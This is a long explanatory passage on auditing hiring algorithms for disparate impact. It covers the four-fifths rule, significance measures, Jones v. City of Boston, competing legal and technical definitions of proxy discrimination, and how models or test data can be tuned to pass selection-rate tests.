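With enough applicants, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a model selects 50% of 100,000 people in one group and 49% of 100,000 in another, the impact ratio is 0.98 and z is about 4.5. With the same rates and 1,000 people in each group, z would be about 0.45. Real groups of applicants differ in many small ways, so their underlying pass rates are rarely exactly equal. When a model scores hundreds of thousands of people, a significant result may therefore reflect little more than the size of the sample.

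### Measures of practical significance

Measures of practical significance are supposed to deal with this by showing whether the gap is large enough to matter. The impact ratio is one such measure, and Mitratech, a compliance-software company, describes several others.

The odds ratio takes account of both selections and rejections. Group A's odds of selection at the invented employer are 400 to 600, or 0.67, and group B's are 150 to 350, or 0.43, so the odds ratio is 1.56. Using the odds of rejection instead gives the reciprocal, so the gap is the same size either way. The odds ratio also reverses which of Raghavan and Kim's two employers has the larger gap. The employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other has an odds ratio of 1.3, and the one that hires 90% and 73% has an odds ratio of 3.3.

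Cohen's h transforms both rates before subtracting them, so that gaps near 0% or 100% count for more than equal gaps in the middle. For the invented employer, h is 0.21. Mitratech treats h as large from 0.80, which the employer would reach only if group B's selection rate fell from 30% to about 8%. Whether general statistics would label a gap "large" does not determine whether an employer ought to explain it.

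A simple check for fragile results, sometimes called the flip-flop rule, is to recalculate the gap as if the employer had selected one more person from the group with the lower selection rate. For the employer with 30 applicants, the gap disappears. For the invented employer, one more recommendation from group B raises the ratio from 0.750 to 0.755, and reaching 0.8 would take ten.

### Jones v. City of Boston

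In 1999, Boston's police department began testing its officers' hair for drugs every year. It fired officers who tested positive for cocaine unless a medical review or a second test cleared them, or they accepted treatment and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days. Ten black plaintiffs, most of them fired officers, denied using cocaine and sued.

Between 1999 and 2006, black officers and cadets took 4,222 tests, of which 55 were positive, and white officers and cadets took 10,835, of which 30 were positive. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, so the impact ratio was 0.99. In the worst year for black officers, it was 0.97. But black officers tested positive 4.7 times as often as white officers. The formula above gives a z of about 7.5. The department's own experts, who seem to have used a slightly different method, calculated 7.14.

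The trial judge ruled for the city. According to a law-firm blog post by Califano and Kappelman (2012), he wanted a disparity "sufficiently substantial" to suggest that the test had caused it, and he used the four-fifths rule as a guide. The First Circuit reversed the ruling in 2014. It held that the plaintiffs had made a prima facie case because the evidence all but ruled out chance and Title VII did not also require them to show practical significance.

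The city also objected that the same officers had taken the test year after year, so the results were not independent. The judges set this aside because the city had barely developed the point. The objection probably would not have helped the city much, because repetition is not an issue within a single year, and z was 3.43 in 1999 and 4.41 in 2002. Both are well above the 2.73 or so that a Bonferroni correction for eight yearly tests would require.

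The case is relevant to hidden proxies because the plaintiffs alleged one. Their experts argued that melanin, which tends to be higher in black people's hair, binds cocaine from the environment, and that some cosmetic treatments make this worse. If so, the test partly measured hair type. The city's experts replied that urine and blood tests showed similar racial differences, and that no Asian-American in the department had ever tested positive, although most Asian-Americans have at least as much melanin. A z of 7 is equally compatible with both explanations.

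When the case returned in 2016, the First Circuit took up the remaining steps. Mealey's (2017) reported that the judges accepted the hair test as job-related but thought a reasonable fact-finder could conclude that another method would have met the department's needs with less impact on black workers. The case therefore continued at the third step, although the four-fifths rule would have ended it at the start.

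### Whether to require both kinds of significance

The judges in *Jones* conceded that the city's position had some merit. The Guidelines seem to require practical significance for gaps that pass the four-fifths rule. A tiny disparity is unlikely to result from hidden discrimination, which matters more under the Justice Department's view of disparate impact. When the effect is already small, it is also hard to be confident that an alternative would reduce it.

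The deciding factor was the lack of an agreed threshold for how large a gap is large enough. Statisticians have none, and the judges doubted that any single number could work, because the seriousness of the outcome also matters. A slight rise in mild side effects might not count against a drug, but the same rise in deaths could. Likewise, losing a few points on one part of a promotion exam is much less serious than losing a job and being labelled a drug user.

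The judges also expected the rest of the law to screen out trivial cases. Proving a small gap takes a large sample, employers can still show business necessity, and a plaintiff who relies on a large sample has to prove with equal confidence that an alternative would do less harm. On a blog about workplace class actions, Maatman and Riley (2014) objected that the judges had rejected practical significance as unpredictable and then relied on job-relatedness, itself "a prime example of unpredictability". They have a point, since Congress never defined job-relatedness.

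Employers also complain that significance tests penalize large companies. Raghavan and Kim cite an article by three industrial psychologists with the subtitle "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad". In the example of 50% against 49%, a company with 1,000 applicants in each group passes the test and a company with 100,000 fails, though both select at the same rates. This seems a fair objection to liability. But the larger company's gap also amounts to 1,000 missed selections, compared with ten at the smaller one.

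A small average gap can hide a severe effect on a few people, which matters when looking for proxies. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 people in the lower group attended a particular college, nobody in the other group did, and the model rejects everyone who attended it. If the model selects exactly half of everybody else, the selection rates are 50% and 49%. The z of 4.5 reveals a problem that the ratio of 0.98 does not, but it can't identify the college as the cause.

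### How courts use the rule and how software changed it

Courts have never treated 0.8 as the line between lawful and unlawful. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that the rule had drawn technical criticism and was only a rule of thumb for judges. Years before *Jones*, the First Circuit rejected a plaintiff's reliance on the rule because the sample was too small. In *Jones*, it was equally sceptical of a defendant who relied on the rule with a very large sample. The Sixth Circuit has used the rule as a starting point, but held in *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005) that passing it does not prove the absence of adverse impact.

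The rule still has some influence. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court cited pass rates of 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59, in support of an undisputed prima facie case. Not every court agrees with the First Circuit about small gaps. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found no disparate impact where the difference was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude". Raghavan and Kim read the case law as making a ratio below 0.8 neither necessary nor sufficient. This should remain true if the EEOC completes its rescission, because courts get their significance tests from statistics and not from the Guidelines.

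Software developers took the rule more literally. Watkins and Chen traced how a computer-science paper by Feldman and colleagues turned an enforcement practice into a definition. Under the Guidelines, certain agencies generally regard a low ratio as evidence about hiring, whereas under the paper's formula a data set "has disparate impact" if the ratio is 0.8 or less, whatever the decision is about. The formula also uses the majority group as the baseline instead of the group with the highest selection rate, which can change the result. If a model selects 30% of the majority and 40% of a minority, the Guidelines' ratio is 0.75, but the formula gives 1.33 and no disparate impact.

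The idea then spread through fairness toolkits, packages of code that developers use to check their models. Watkins and Chen examined seven in February 2022, and six suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for Audit-AI, from pymetrics, called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other statistics, such as false-positive rates, for which the threshold has no legal basis. A mortgage-monitoring product used the threshold in lending, although federal lending regulations do not mention it. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn did not suggest 80%, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who had looked there for a threshold, found none, and taken 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

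Watkins and Chen put the toolkits' combined downloads at more than 600,000. This figure overstates how widely the mistake has spread, because about 390,000 of those downloads were of Fairlearn, and one developer can download a package many times. Their main criticism is still convincing. A developer who sees "disparate impact: pass" could easily believe that a legal question has been answered, and some vendors adjust their models until that message appears.

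The EEOC tried to correct the misunderstanding in *Select Issues*, its 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms. The agency called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that it might not accept compliance as proof that a procedure was lawful. It suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on a standard that courts often use, such as statistical significance.

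### What to report together

An auditor should publish the raw counts for every group at every stage, since anyone can work out all the other measures from them. After that, the most useful combination is probably the impact ratio with its margin of error, the ratio of rejection rates, the shortfall and the p-value or z. The shortfall is the number of additional people in the lower group who would have passed at the higher group's rate. The examples in this section look very different from one another on these measures:

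| | Pass rates | Impact ratio (95% interval) | Lower ÷ higher rejection rate | Shortfall | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented employer | 40% and 30% | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.87) | 0.86 | 50 | 3.79 |
| 30 applicants | 40% and 30% | 0.75 (0.25 to 2.2) | 0.86 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 200,000 applicants | 50% and 49% | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0.98 | 1,000 | 4.47 |
| Boston hair tests | 99.7% and 98.7% | 0.99 (0.986 to 0.993) | 0.21 | 43 | 7.55 |

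The intervals are approximate, especially for the 30 applicants, but they give a range of plausible values for the underlying ratio, which neither the observed ratio nor z does. The invented employer's interval excludes 1, so there is good evidence of a real gap, but it includes 0.8, so the auditor cannot be confident that the underlying ratio fails the four-fifths rule. The auditor should record the result for the 30 applicants as inconclusive, not as a failure. A ratio of 0.95 from the same 30 people would be just as inconclusive.

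None of these figures should serve as a pass mark on its own. A gap deserves investigation if it is statistically significant and substantial on any measure of size, including the rejection ratio, the measure that stands out in the Boston data. If a gap is significant but small on every measure, it is still worth checking quickly whether there are a handful of people whom the model always rejects. The auditor should also report the number of comparisons, the results before and after correction, and how large a gap the test could realistically have detected in each job. An employer with 300 applicants and no significant result has learned very little, and the auditor should say so in the report.

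## What counts as a proxy

The invented employer's gap is too large to be chance, so its auditor will want to know what causes it. The obvious candidate is the input that records whether an applicant lives more than 15 miles from the site, which is true of half of group B's applicants and 5% of group A's. Evolv, a real company that predicted which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) that Evolv dropped the input because residential segregation could tie it to race, while other companies kept using it. Whether Evolv removed a proxy or a legitimate predictor depends on how "proxy" is defined.

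### Two meanings of the word

In writing about discrimination, a proxy is usually an input that stands in for a group, as a zip code can for race. Statisticians more often mean something measurable that stands in for something they cannot observe. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, note that early US case law fits the statisticians' sense. Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs*, used a high-school diploma as a sign of competence, though it was a poor one. The diploma also carried information about race, so it was a proxy in both senses.

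With a learned model, the second kind of substitution happens when developers choose the label. Nobody can directly record whether someone is a good employee, so developers use a stand-in such as a supervisor's rating or a sales figure. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a company that looks for people who are rarely late. If people from immigrant backgrounds live further from work on average, traffic and unreliable buses will make them late more often. A model trained on that label will score them lower even if they outperform their colleagues in every other way.

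Both kinds of proxy can affect the same model. In this example, lateness is the stand-in label, and distance is a group proxy that helps to predict it. If the company deleted the distance input but kept the label, the model would learn to rely on whatever other inputs predicted lateness.

### How group information survives deletion

Deleting the field for race or sex may leave the same information in other columns, sometimes in just one. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines US census records that researchers often use to test models, in which one column gives each person's relationship to the householder. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, one was female, and of the 2,331 listed as wives, three were male.

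In other cases, a proxy takes two inputs together. Suppose a school had only male pupils until 1995 and has had equal numbers of boys and girls since. An employer receives applications from 50 people who graduated before the change and 200 who graduated after it. Someone who knew only the school could say that 60% of these applicants are men, and graduation year alone would reveal very little about an applicant's sex. Anyone who knows both can identify 50 of the men with certainty. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) reports a similar combination in German data on loan applicants. No woman in the data was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so a model that rewards this combination rewards only men.

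Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that a model with enough inputs will learn how much group membership matters to the label, whether or not membership is itself an input.

This can happen without anyone working out which group an applicant belongs to. Suppose the invented employer's vendor trained the model on 3,000 past employees, 2,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the share of each group living far away was the same as among the applicants. The label is whether a supervisor gave the employee a good rating. Suppose also that supervisors underrate group B, so that 62% of group A and 38% of group B have good ratings, wherever they live. A model with a field for group would learn the 24-point difference and give distance no weight. Without that field, the model can use only the difference by distance,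 which is that 57% of nearby employees and 42% of distant ones have good ratings, so it marks distant applicants down.

Because distance is a rough guide to group, deleting the field shrinks the average difference between the groups' predicted ratings from 24 points to about 7 instead of removing it. Other inputs that correlate with the group would restore more of the difference. Deleting the field also shifts the penalty, so that people in group B who live nearby escape it and the few people in group A who live far away share it.

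Redundant encoding may be weaker in practice than in theory. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* describes a test on the health records of more than 7.7 million patients, in which researchers first predicted race from names and addresses. Adding other health information improved their predictions only slightly, and substantial errors remained. This is good evidence that adding data does not automatically reveal race, but it is less reassuring about hiring. Distance could account for the invented employer's whole gap, even though guessing group from distance alone would be right for only 80% of applicants, compared with 67% for always guessing group A.

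### How the definitions differ

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared earlier definitions and broke them into parts. The two most common are capacity, meaning how well an input reveals the group, and use, meaning that the input affects the model's output. If, as before, distance accounts for the invented employer's whole gap, then distance has both. Of the 300 distant applicants, 250 belong to group B, and the model recommends about 19% of distant applicants and 41% of nearby ones.

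Much of the disagreement is over whether it matters why the input is useful. Suppose instead that the supervisors were fair, but long commutes made people late and tired, so in both groups 57% of nearby employees and 42% of distant ones earned good ratings. Once the vendor deletes the group field, the figures for distance and ratings are the same as under the biased supervisors, and training on them would produce the same model.

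#### Deliberate substitutes

Under the oldest definition, a proxy is a neutral criterion that someone chooses because it tracks a group. The standard example is redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve mostly black neighbourhoods after the law stopped them from openly considering race.

*Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) was a less clear case, in which an employer fired an employee because his pension was close to vesting. The Supreme Court held that years of service correlate with age but are distinct from it, so firing him for that reason was not in itself age discrimination. It would have been different if the employer had targeted employees close to vesting on the assumption that they were older. By the same reasoning, distance is a proxy only if somebody chose it to keep group B out, and nobody made such a choice in the examples of the biased supervisors and the long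 commutes.

#### Inputs that predict because of the group

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that harms a group and is useful, at least in part, because it does so. Intent is not required. One way to check for a proxy is to control for group membership and see whether the input still predicts anything. If the cause is biased supervisors, distant and nearby employees in the same group have the same ratings, so distance no longer predicts anything and is a proxy. If the cause is long commutes, the 15-point difference remains within each group, so distance is not a proxy. The model and the harm to group B are the same in both cases.

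An input can also be a proxy for one trait but not another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership probably predicts claims because it is a sign of genetic risk, and it would stop predicting them if the insurer knew each person's genes, but not if the insurer knew each person's race. The model therefore discriminates by proxy on genetic risk but not on race, even if most of the people it harms are black.

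Better data can sometimes prevent proxy discrimination. If a job calls for tall people and a model has no data on height, it might learn to favour men through something like their Netflix viewing. Adding height would make that proxy unnecessary. But Prince and Schwarcz think proxy discrimination is practically inevitable when no neutral data can supply the predictive information that group membership carries. The biased ratings seem to be such a case, because no neutral fact about an employee predicts a supervisor's prejudice as well as the employee's group does.

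According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), the US Federal Reserve uses a narrower definition, under which an input is a proxy only if all of its predictive power comes from its association with the group. If supervisors were biased and long commutes also made people late, commuting distance would be a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition but not under the Federal Reserve's.

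#### Association plus influence

Datta and colleagues count as a proxy any calculation inside the model that is strongly associated with the group and can change the final output, whatever the reason for the association. The association has to run both ways. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals the user's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number, so the locker number is not a proxy. The choice of room is a proxy because room and sex each reveal the other. They require this because, with enough inputs, some combination will nearly always predict the group, and a one-way test would rule out most models.

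Both conditions are matters of degree, and the auditor sets the thresholds. On the scale of association from 0 to 1, the distance input in the invented example scores 0.14. If distance is unrelated to the rest of the score, giving each applicant the distance of another applicant picked at random would change about 7% of the decisions. A strict auditor would call this proxy use, though a lenient one might not. Neither would need to know whether supervisors or commutes were to blame.

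Proxy use does not always produce a gap in outcomes between groups. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip codes to favour white applicants, then hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Loan offers end up unrelated to race, but the bank is still using zip codes as a proxy for it.

On this account, only unacceptable uses of a proxy count as proxy discrimination. A person has to judge whether each use is acceptable, for example because of business necessity.

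#### Causal paths

Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a causal definition in 2017, which Tschantz discusses, as do Weerts and colleagues. Under this definition, an input can be a proxy only if the protected trait is a direct or indirect cause of it. Proxy discrimination occurs if changing that input would change the model's output, directly or through its effects on other inputs.

Distance meets this definition if landlords have kept group B out of the neighbourhoods near the site, because group membership then affects where people live and, through that, their scores. Suppose instead that the groups are religions, and most of the distant applicants grew up in a town where nearly everybody belongs to group B. Growing up there explains both their religion and their address, so distance is not a proxy, even though it correlates with the group just as strongly as in the first case.

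The result can also change when a test includes an input's effects on other inputs. Suppose the model subtracts ten points from applicants who live far away, but cheaper housing there lets them stay longer in each job, for which the model adds ten points. Distance then has no overall effect on the score, so Kilbertus and colleagues would find no proxy discrimination, but Datta and colleagues could still find proxy use because they hold the other inputs fixed.

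The requirement that the trait cause the input seems too narrow. Tschantz gives the example of an employer that wants to avoid people with high healthcare costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health explains both the willingness and the low costs. Neither causes the other, but most people would probably still call the question a proxy.

#### Inextricable links in EU law

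EU law distinguishes direct discrimination (treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected trait) from indirect discrimination (applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage). These roughly match disparate treatment and disparate impact, except that direct discrimination does not require intent. Weerts and colleagues therefore argue that a model can discriminate directly without anyone meaning it to, if an input is "inextricably linked" to the trait and significantly influences a worse outcome for someone. The EU's Court of Justice has found such a link between pregnancy and sex.

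British courts, whose reasoning Weerts and colleagues use to interpret the EU cases, apply a strict test. A criterion is a proxy for a trait only if everyone it disadvantages has the trait, though it need not disadvantage everyone with the trait. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone this disadvantaged was a man aged 60 to 64, and it didn't matter that other men were unaffected.

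The Court of Justice has been less strict. In *WABE* (2021) it said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs could be direct discrimination, since some religions require head coverings. The ban would not have met the British test, because some people wear such signs for purely political reasons.

The invented distance input fails the British test because 50 of the 300 distant applicants belong to group A. It would probably fail in the Court of Justice too. Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a deterministic link, not just a statistical one, and even a perfect correlation may not be enough. In the census records, all 23 people from Laos were Asian or Pacific Islander, but the Court held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. Courts have not yet decided how far they will accept combinations of inputs,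 such as school and graduation year.

| Is distance a proxy? | If supervisors underrate group B | If long commutes lower ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate substitute | No | No |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | No |
| Datta and colleagues | Yes, if the thresholds are low | Yes, if the thresholds are low |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Only if group affects where people live | Only if group affects where people live |
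| Weerts and colleagues | Probably not | Probably not |

### Why the label matters in court

In the US, deliberately using a proxy for a protected trait is disparate treatment, and an employer generally can't excuse it by showing that the proxy predicts performance. Unintentional use of a proxy falls under disparate impact, where business necessity is a defence. The distinction matters more now that the EEOC plans to rely on disparate impact as little as possible.

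The defence is easier to use when a model is accurate. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that proxies are a problem of models being "too good", since the input predicts what the employer is looking for. Prince and Schwarcz expect employers to win most such cases. Tschantz summarises an argument by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich that employers should have to show that a model's scores explain job performance and don't merely correlate with it. An employer with biased supervisors would probably fail that test.

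An audit could change which kind of claim applies. Prince and Schwarcz assume that a model's discrimination is unintentional unless someone designed the model to discriminate or knowingly keeps using it. On that view, an employer who learns that distance works only as a substitute for group, and keeps it, is in a worse position than one who never checked. Grimmelmann and Westreich worry that a rule based only on knowledge would discourage employers from examining their models. This is a serious drawback, because finding hidden proxies depends on employers' willingness to look for them.

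In EU law, employers can justify indirect discrimination if the practice is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. They can justify direct discrimination only on very limited grounds, and accuracy is not one of them. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. Claimants therefore have good reason to argue that an input is inextricably linked to a trait. But they need evidence about how the model uses the input, which a comparison of selection rates does not provide.

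### The objection that everything correlates

Almost every useful input correlates with some group. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) pointed out that accurate decisions often depend on such inputs, and that it is not obvious when a correlation becomes worrying.

Tschantz takes the objection further by pointing out that the strength of a correlation depends on the population, so an input might reveal race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole. An auditor who tries enough inputs on enough populations could call nearly any input a proxy, sometimes absurdly. For example, the gene variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia is more common in some racial groups than others, but it would be odd to call a test for the variant a proxy for race when doctors use it to predict the disease. Tschantz concludes that a precise ban on proxy discrimination would be either artificially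 narrow or so broad that it ruled out almost all classification. He would keep the term for a cluster of related concerns.

Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the sickle-cell test is not a proxy, because the variant predicts the disease whatever a person's race. The definition is hard to apply because an auditor has to find out why an input predicts the label, which requires data on group membership and some understanding of what the label measures.

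Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, treats being a proxy as a matter of degree. Half of the invented employer's group B applicants live far away, compared with 5% of its group A applicants, so learning that an applicant lives far away multiplies the odds that they belong to group B by ten. An organisation could compare that figure with the figures for inputs it already accepts. Lenders, for example, use credit scores even though these differ between groups. Regulators have not supplied a threshold. Comparing inputs in this way would make decisions more consistent, but it takes the threshold from existing practice, which may be too lenient.

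The best defense of adverse-impact testing is probably that US law does not ban an input merely because it correlates with a group. An employer has to justify a practice only if it causes a substantial gap between groups. An auditor therefore doesn't need to decide whether to call distance a proxy before reporting how strongly it reveals group membership, how many decisions it changes, and whether it predicts ratings within each group.

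## What a passed or failed test shows about proxies

Auditors often have nothing but selection rates to go on. For the invented employer, that means rates of 40% and 30%, with no sign of how far anyone lives from the site. The ratio of 0.75 fits a model that relies on distance, but it fits a model without any proxy equally well. A ratio of 1 is no easier to interpret. The employer might have bought any of these three models:

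| Recommended by | Nearby, group A | Distant, group A | Nearby, group B | Distant, group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance model | 390 of 950 (41%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Skills-test model | 380 of 950 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Offsetting model | 390 of 950 (41%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 1.00 |

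### Failing with and without a proxy

The distance model treats the two groups almost identically at any given distance. Group B has a lower recommendation rate because half of its applicants live far away. If only 5% of them did, as in group A, the model would recommend 39% of group B (5% × 20% + 95% × 40%). Distance therefore accounts for about nine of the ten percentage points between the groups.

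The model fails the four-fifths rule, but the result doesn't identify distance as the proxy. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that an employer with a failing audit, or an applicant who wants to contest a rejection, needs to know which decisions and factors produced the gap, and group figures don't show either.

Suppose the skills-test model ignores distance and scores applicants for a packing job only on a timed packing test, and fewer people in group B have done this kind of work before. The gap is then ten points among both nearby and distant applicants. If speed on the test carries over to the job, the model uses no proxy, yet its selection rates are the same as the distance model's.

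In real hiring, too, even the lowest possible impact ratio can leave open whether an examination measures what the job needs. Cleveland hired no women as firefighters in 1983, which is an impact ratio of zero. According to Quimbee's *Zamlen v. City of Cleveland*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed, the city's examination imitated the work. Candidates lifted a barbell as if tearing out a ceiling with a pike pole, and dragged a dummy as if rescuing someone. There was evidence that people with higher scores also got higher ratings from supervisors, though this is not conclusive because supervisors can be biased too. The trial court ruled for the city.

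The pymetrics results are ambiguous in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues connected the adverse impact they found to earlier work on proxy discrimination, but they could not judge whether the models picked good employees. The selection rates do not show whether some feature of the games carried information about race and little else, or measured an ability the job required.

### Passing with a proxy

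The offsetting model penalises distance exactly as the distance model does, but it also gives credit for having worked at a large warehouse near the site. Suppose the warehouse closed last year and most of its workers belonged to group B. The credit raises the number of nearby group B applicants recommended from 100 to 150. Group B's overall rate rises to 40%, the same as group A's, so the model passes with a ratio of 1.

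The 250 distant applicants in group B still have a selection rate of 20%, and the credit given to former warehouse workers doesn't help them. In *Teal*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that benefits to some members of a group can offset harm to others, but the exam in that case was a separate stage with its own pass rates. Here a single score combines the penalty and the credit, so a distant applicant who sued would probably have trouble showing a disparity.

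*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named the related problem of gaps that appear only when traits such as race and sex are combined. An auditor can check more subgroups but can't demand equality for every possible one, because any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the subgroup consisting of the people it got wrong. Someone has to decide in advance which subgroups matter, and an auditor who had never thought about distance would have no reason to group applicants by it.

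Splitting results by ordinary job characteristics can still reveal disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send shortlists to employers. The records covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. For vacancies in the middle salary band, however, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's, and women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77.

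A ratio of 0.786 is barely below the threshold, and anyone who splits data by sector, salary, contract and age should expect some false alarms. But chance is an unlikely explanation here, because the p-value was below 0.001. The cause of the gap is unclear because the data did not include candidates' skills or experience, the vendor did not disclose how its search ranked people, and the agency's staff chose their own search terms without recording why. The cause could have been a proxy inside TalentClue, a habit among the staff or a real difference in experience.

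The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over in the pipeline, although people that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell discovered this by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. An impact ratio requires at least some applicants from each group, so it cannot detect a barrier that excludes a whole group before applicants are counted.

### Equal rates with unequal errors

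The examples so far have left out whether the model picks the right people. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 250 of the 500 in group B would do the job well, and the model recommends 400 people from group A and 200 from group B. Both selection rates are 40%, so the ratio is 1. Even if every recommendation is correct, the model misses 50 of the 250 qualified people in group B and none in group A.

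A distance penalty could easily do this. If half of group B's qualified applicants live far away, the model might recommend all 125 nearby ones but only 75 of the 125 distant ones. A model that made no mistakes would recommend 40% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.80 against group A, so it would barely pass the four-fifths rule. The model that misses qualified people in group B passes comfortably.

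The errors could be much worse without changing the ratio. If the model were perfect for group A but picked its 200 people from group B at random, about 100 of them would be qualified, and the model would miss the other 150 qualified applicants. As Raghavan and Kim point out, a model that picks at random from both groups passes every test based on selection rates, because such tests don't use the actual outcome. Picking at random from only one group may do more lasting harm, since half of the people recommended from group B would struggle in the job and managers might blame the group instead of the model.

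Employers have little reason to notice the good applicants they reject. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes a company that can screen men more accurately than women, perhaps because its past employees were mostly men. To avoid paying for second-round interviews with unsuitable people, the company can reject more women without meaning to discriminate. If there are plenty of good applicants, wrongly rejecting these women harms them but not the company. Because nobody hires them, there is no record that they would have performed well.

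### Moving the cut-off

An employer can also pass the test by lowering the cut-off without changing the scores. If the invented employer lowered its cut-off until 80% of group A passed, the ratio would rise to 0.89, as calculated earlier. But about 1,160 people would then pass, more than recruiters can interview. If recruiters start at the top of the list and stop after 550, they will have interviewed the same 400 people from group A and 150 from group B who passed the old cut-off, and the ratio will again be 0.75. If they stop after about 130, it will be 0.60.

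In 2000, 120 Memphis police sergeants, about half of them black, took a written test as the first step towards promotion to lieutenant. *Isabel v. City of Memphis*, in the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, records that about 30% of black candidates and 68% of white candidates reached the agreed pass mark of 70, a ratio of 0.44. The psychologist who had developed the test advised the city to lower the mark to 66, citing the test's standard error of 3.84 points. He also gave everybody credit for nine faulty questions. The pass rates rose to 75% for black candidates and 89% for white candidates, a ratio of 0.83.

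The scores still differed. Black candidates averaged 69.17 and white candidates 75.59, a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, which the plaintiffs' expert called large. The gap mattered because the city initially promoted people in order of their rank on the written test, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005). The ranking was not a good guide to merit either. One candidate who scored 66 ranked 71st after the written test but second once the city had counted every component. Thirteen others had ranked so low that the city had to promote them retroactively, with back pay, when it added the results of a practical exercise.

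The trial judge set the four-fifths rule aside and relied on the average scores and on a test of the difference in pass rates, which the expert put at 2.35 standard deviations. (The pooled formula gives about 2.1, which is also statistically significant.)

Comparing average scores, or impact ratios at several points down the list, would expose a cut-off that makes the result look better, but it would not explain why the scores differ. Raghavan and Kim add that newer hiring software may produce no score to compare. A program that extracts skills from résumés or writes a paragraph about each candidate influences the hiring decision without making it, so selection rates are a poor way to test it.

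### Training a model to pass

Courts apply a selection-rate test to past decisions about real applicants to determine whether the employer has to justify them. Developers use the same test as a target before a model makes any decisions. Raghavan and Kim argue that the test loses much of its value when used this way. A good ratio is some evidence about a model whose developers were trying only to predict performance, but it mainly reflects their adjustments if they kept changing the model until the ratio was good.

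Developers usually train a model, compare selection rates, remove inputs that contribute to any large gap, and retrain, repeating these steps until the model passes. Vendors present this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, and sometimes it works. Deleting distance from the invented employer's model could remove nearly the whole gap, if no other input took its place. The procedure also appeals to lawyers, because a model that passes the test a court is likely to use may never have to be justified.

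The loop treats every input that widens the gap the same way, so it would delete the packing test from the skills-test model. It also ends when the ratio reaches 0.8, even if the proxy remains. If the vendor weakened the distance penalty so that 26% of distant applicants passed instead of 20%, the model would recommend 403 people from group A and 165 from group B. The ratio would be 0.82, but distant applicants would still be much less likely to pass than nearby ones.

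Changing the test data is easier still. A vendor could add 100 people from group B, all of whom the model recommends, and raise the group's measured rate from 30% to 42%. Or it could test only 200 people from the other group and 100 from group B. The rates would still be 40% and 30%, but z would fall from 3.79 to 1.69, and the gap would no longer be statistically significant. Neither change would affect real applicants. A vendor might make either change innocently, because it has to guess who will apply.

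#### How training for parity can create a proxy

Some developers use software to search for the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. Psychologists who design hiring tests have long considered selection rates too, but they weigh those rates against the test's validity when deciding whether to change it. Raghavan and Kim worry that automation replaces this judgement with a formula, so developers learn little about the models the software rejected. Developers may also leave things they care about out of the formula, such as not wanting the model to depend heavily on where someone went to college.

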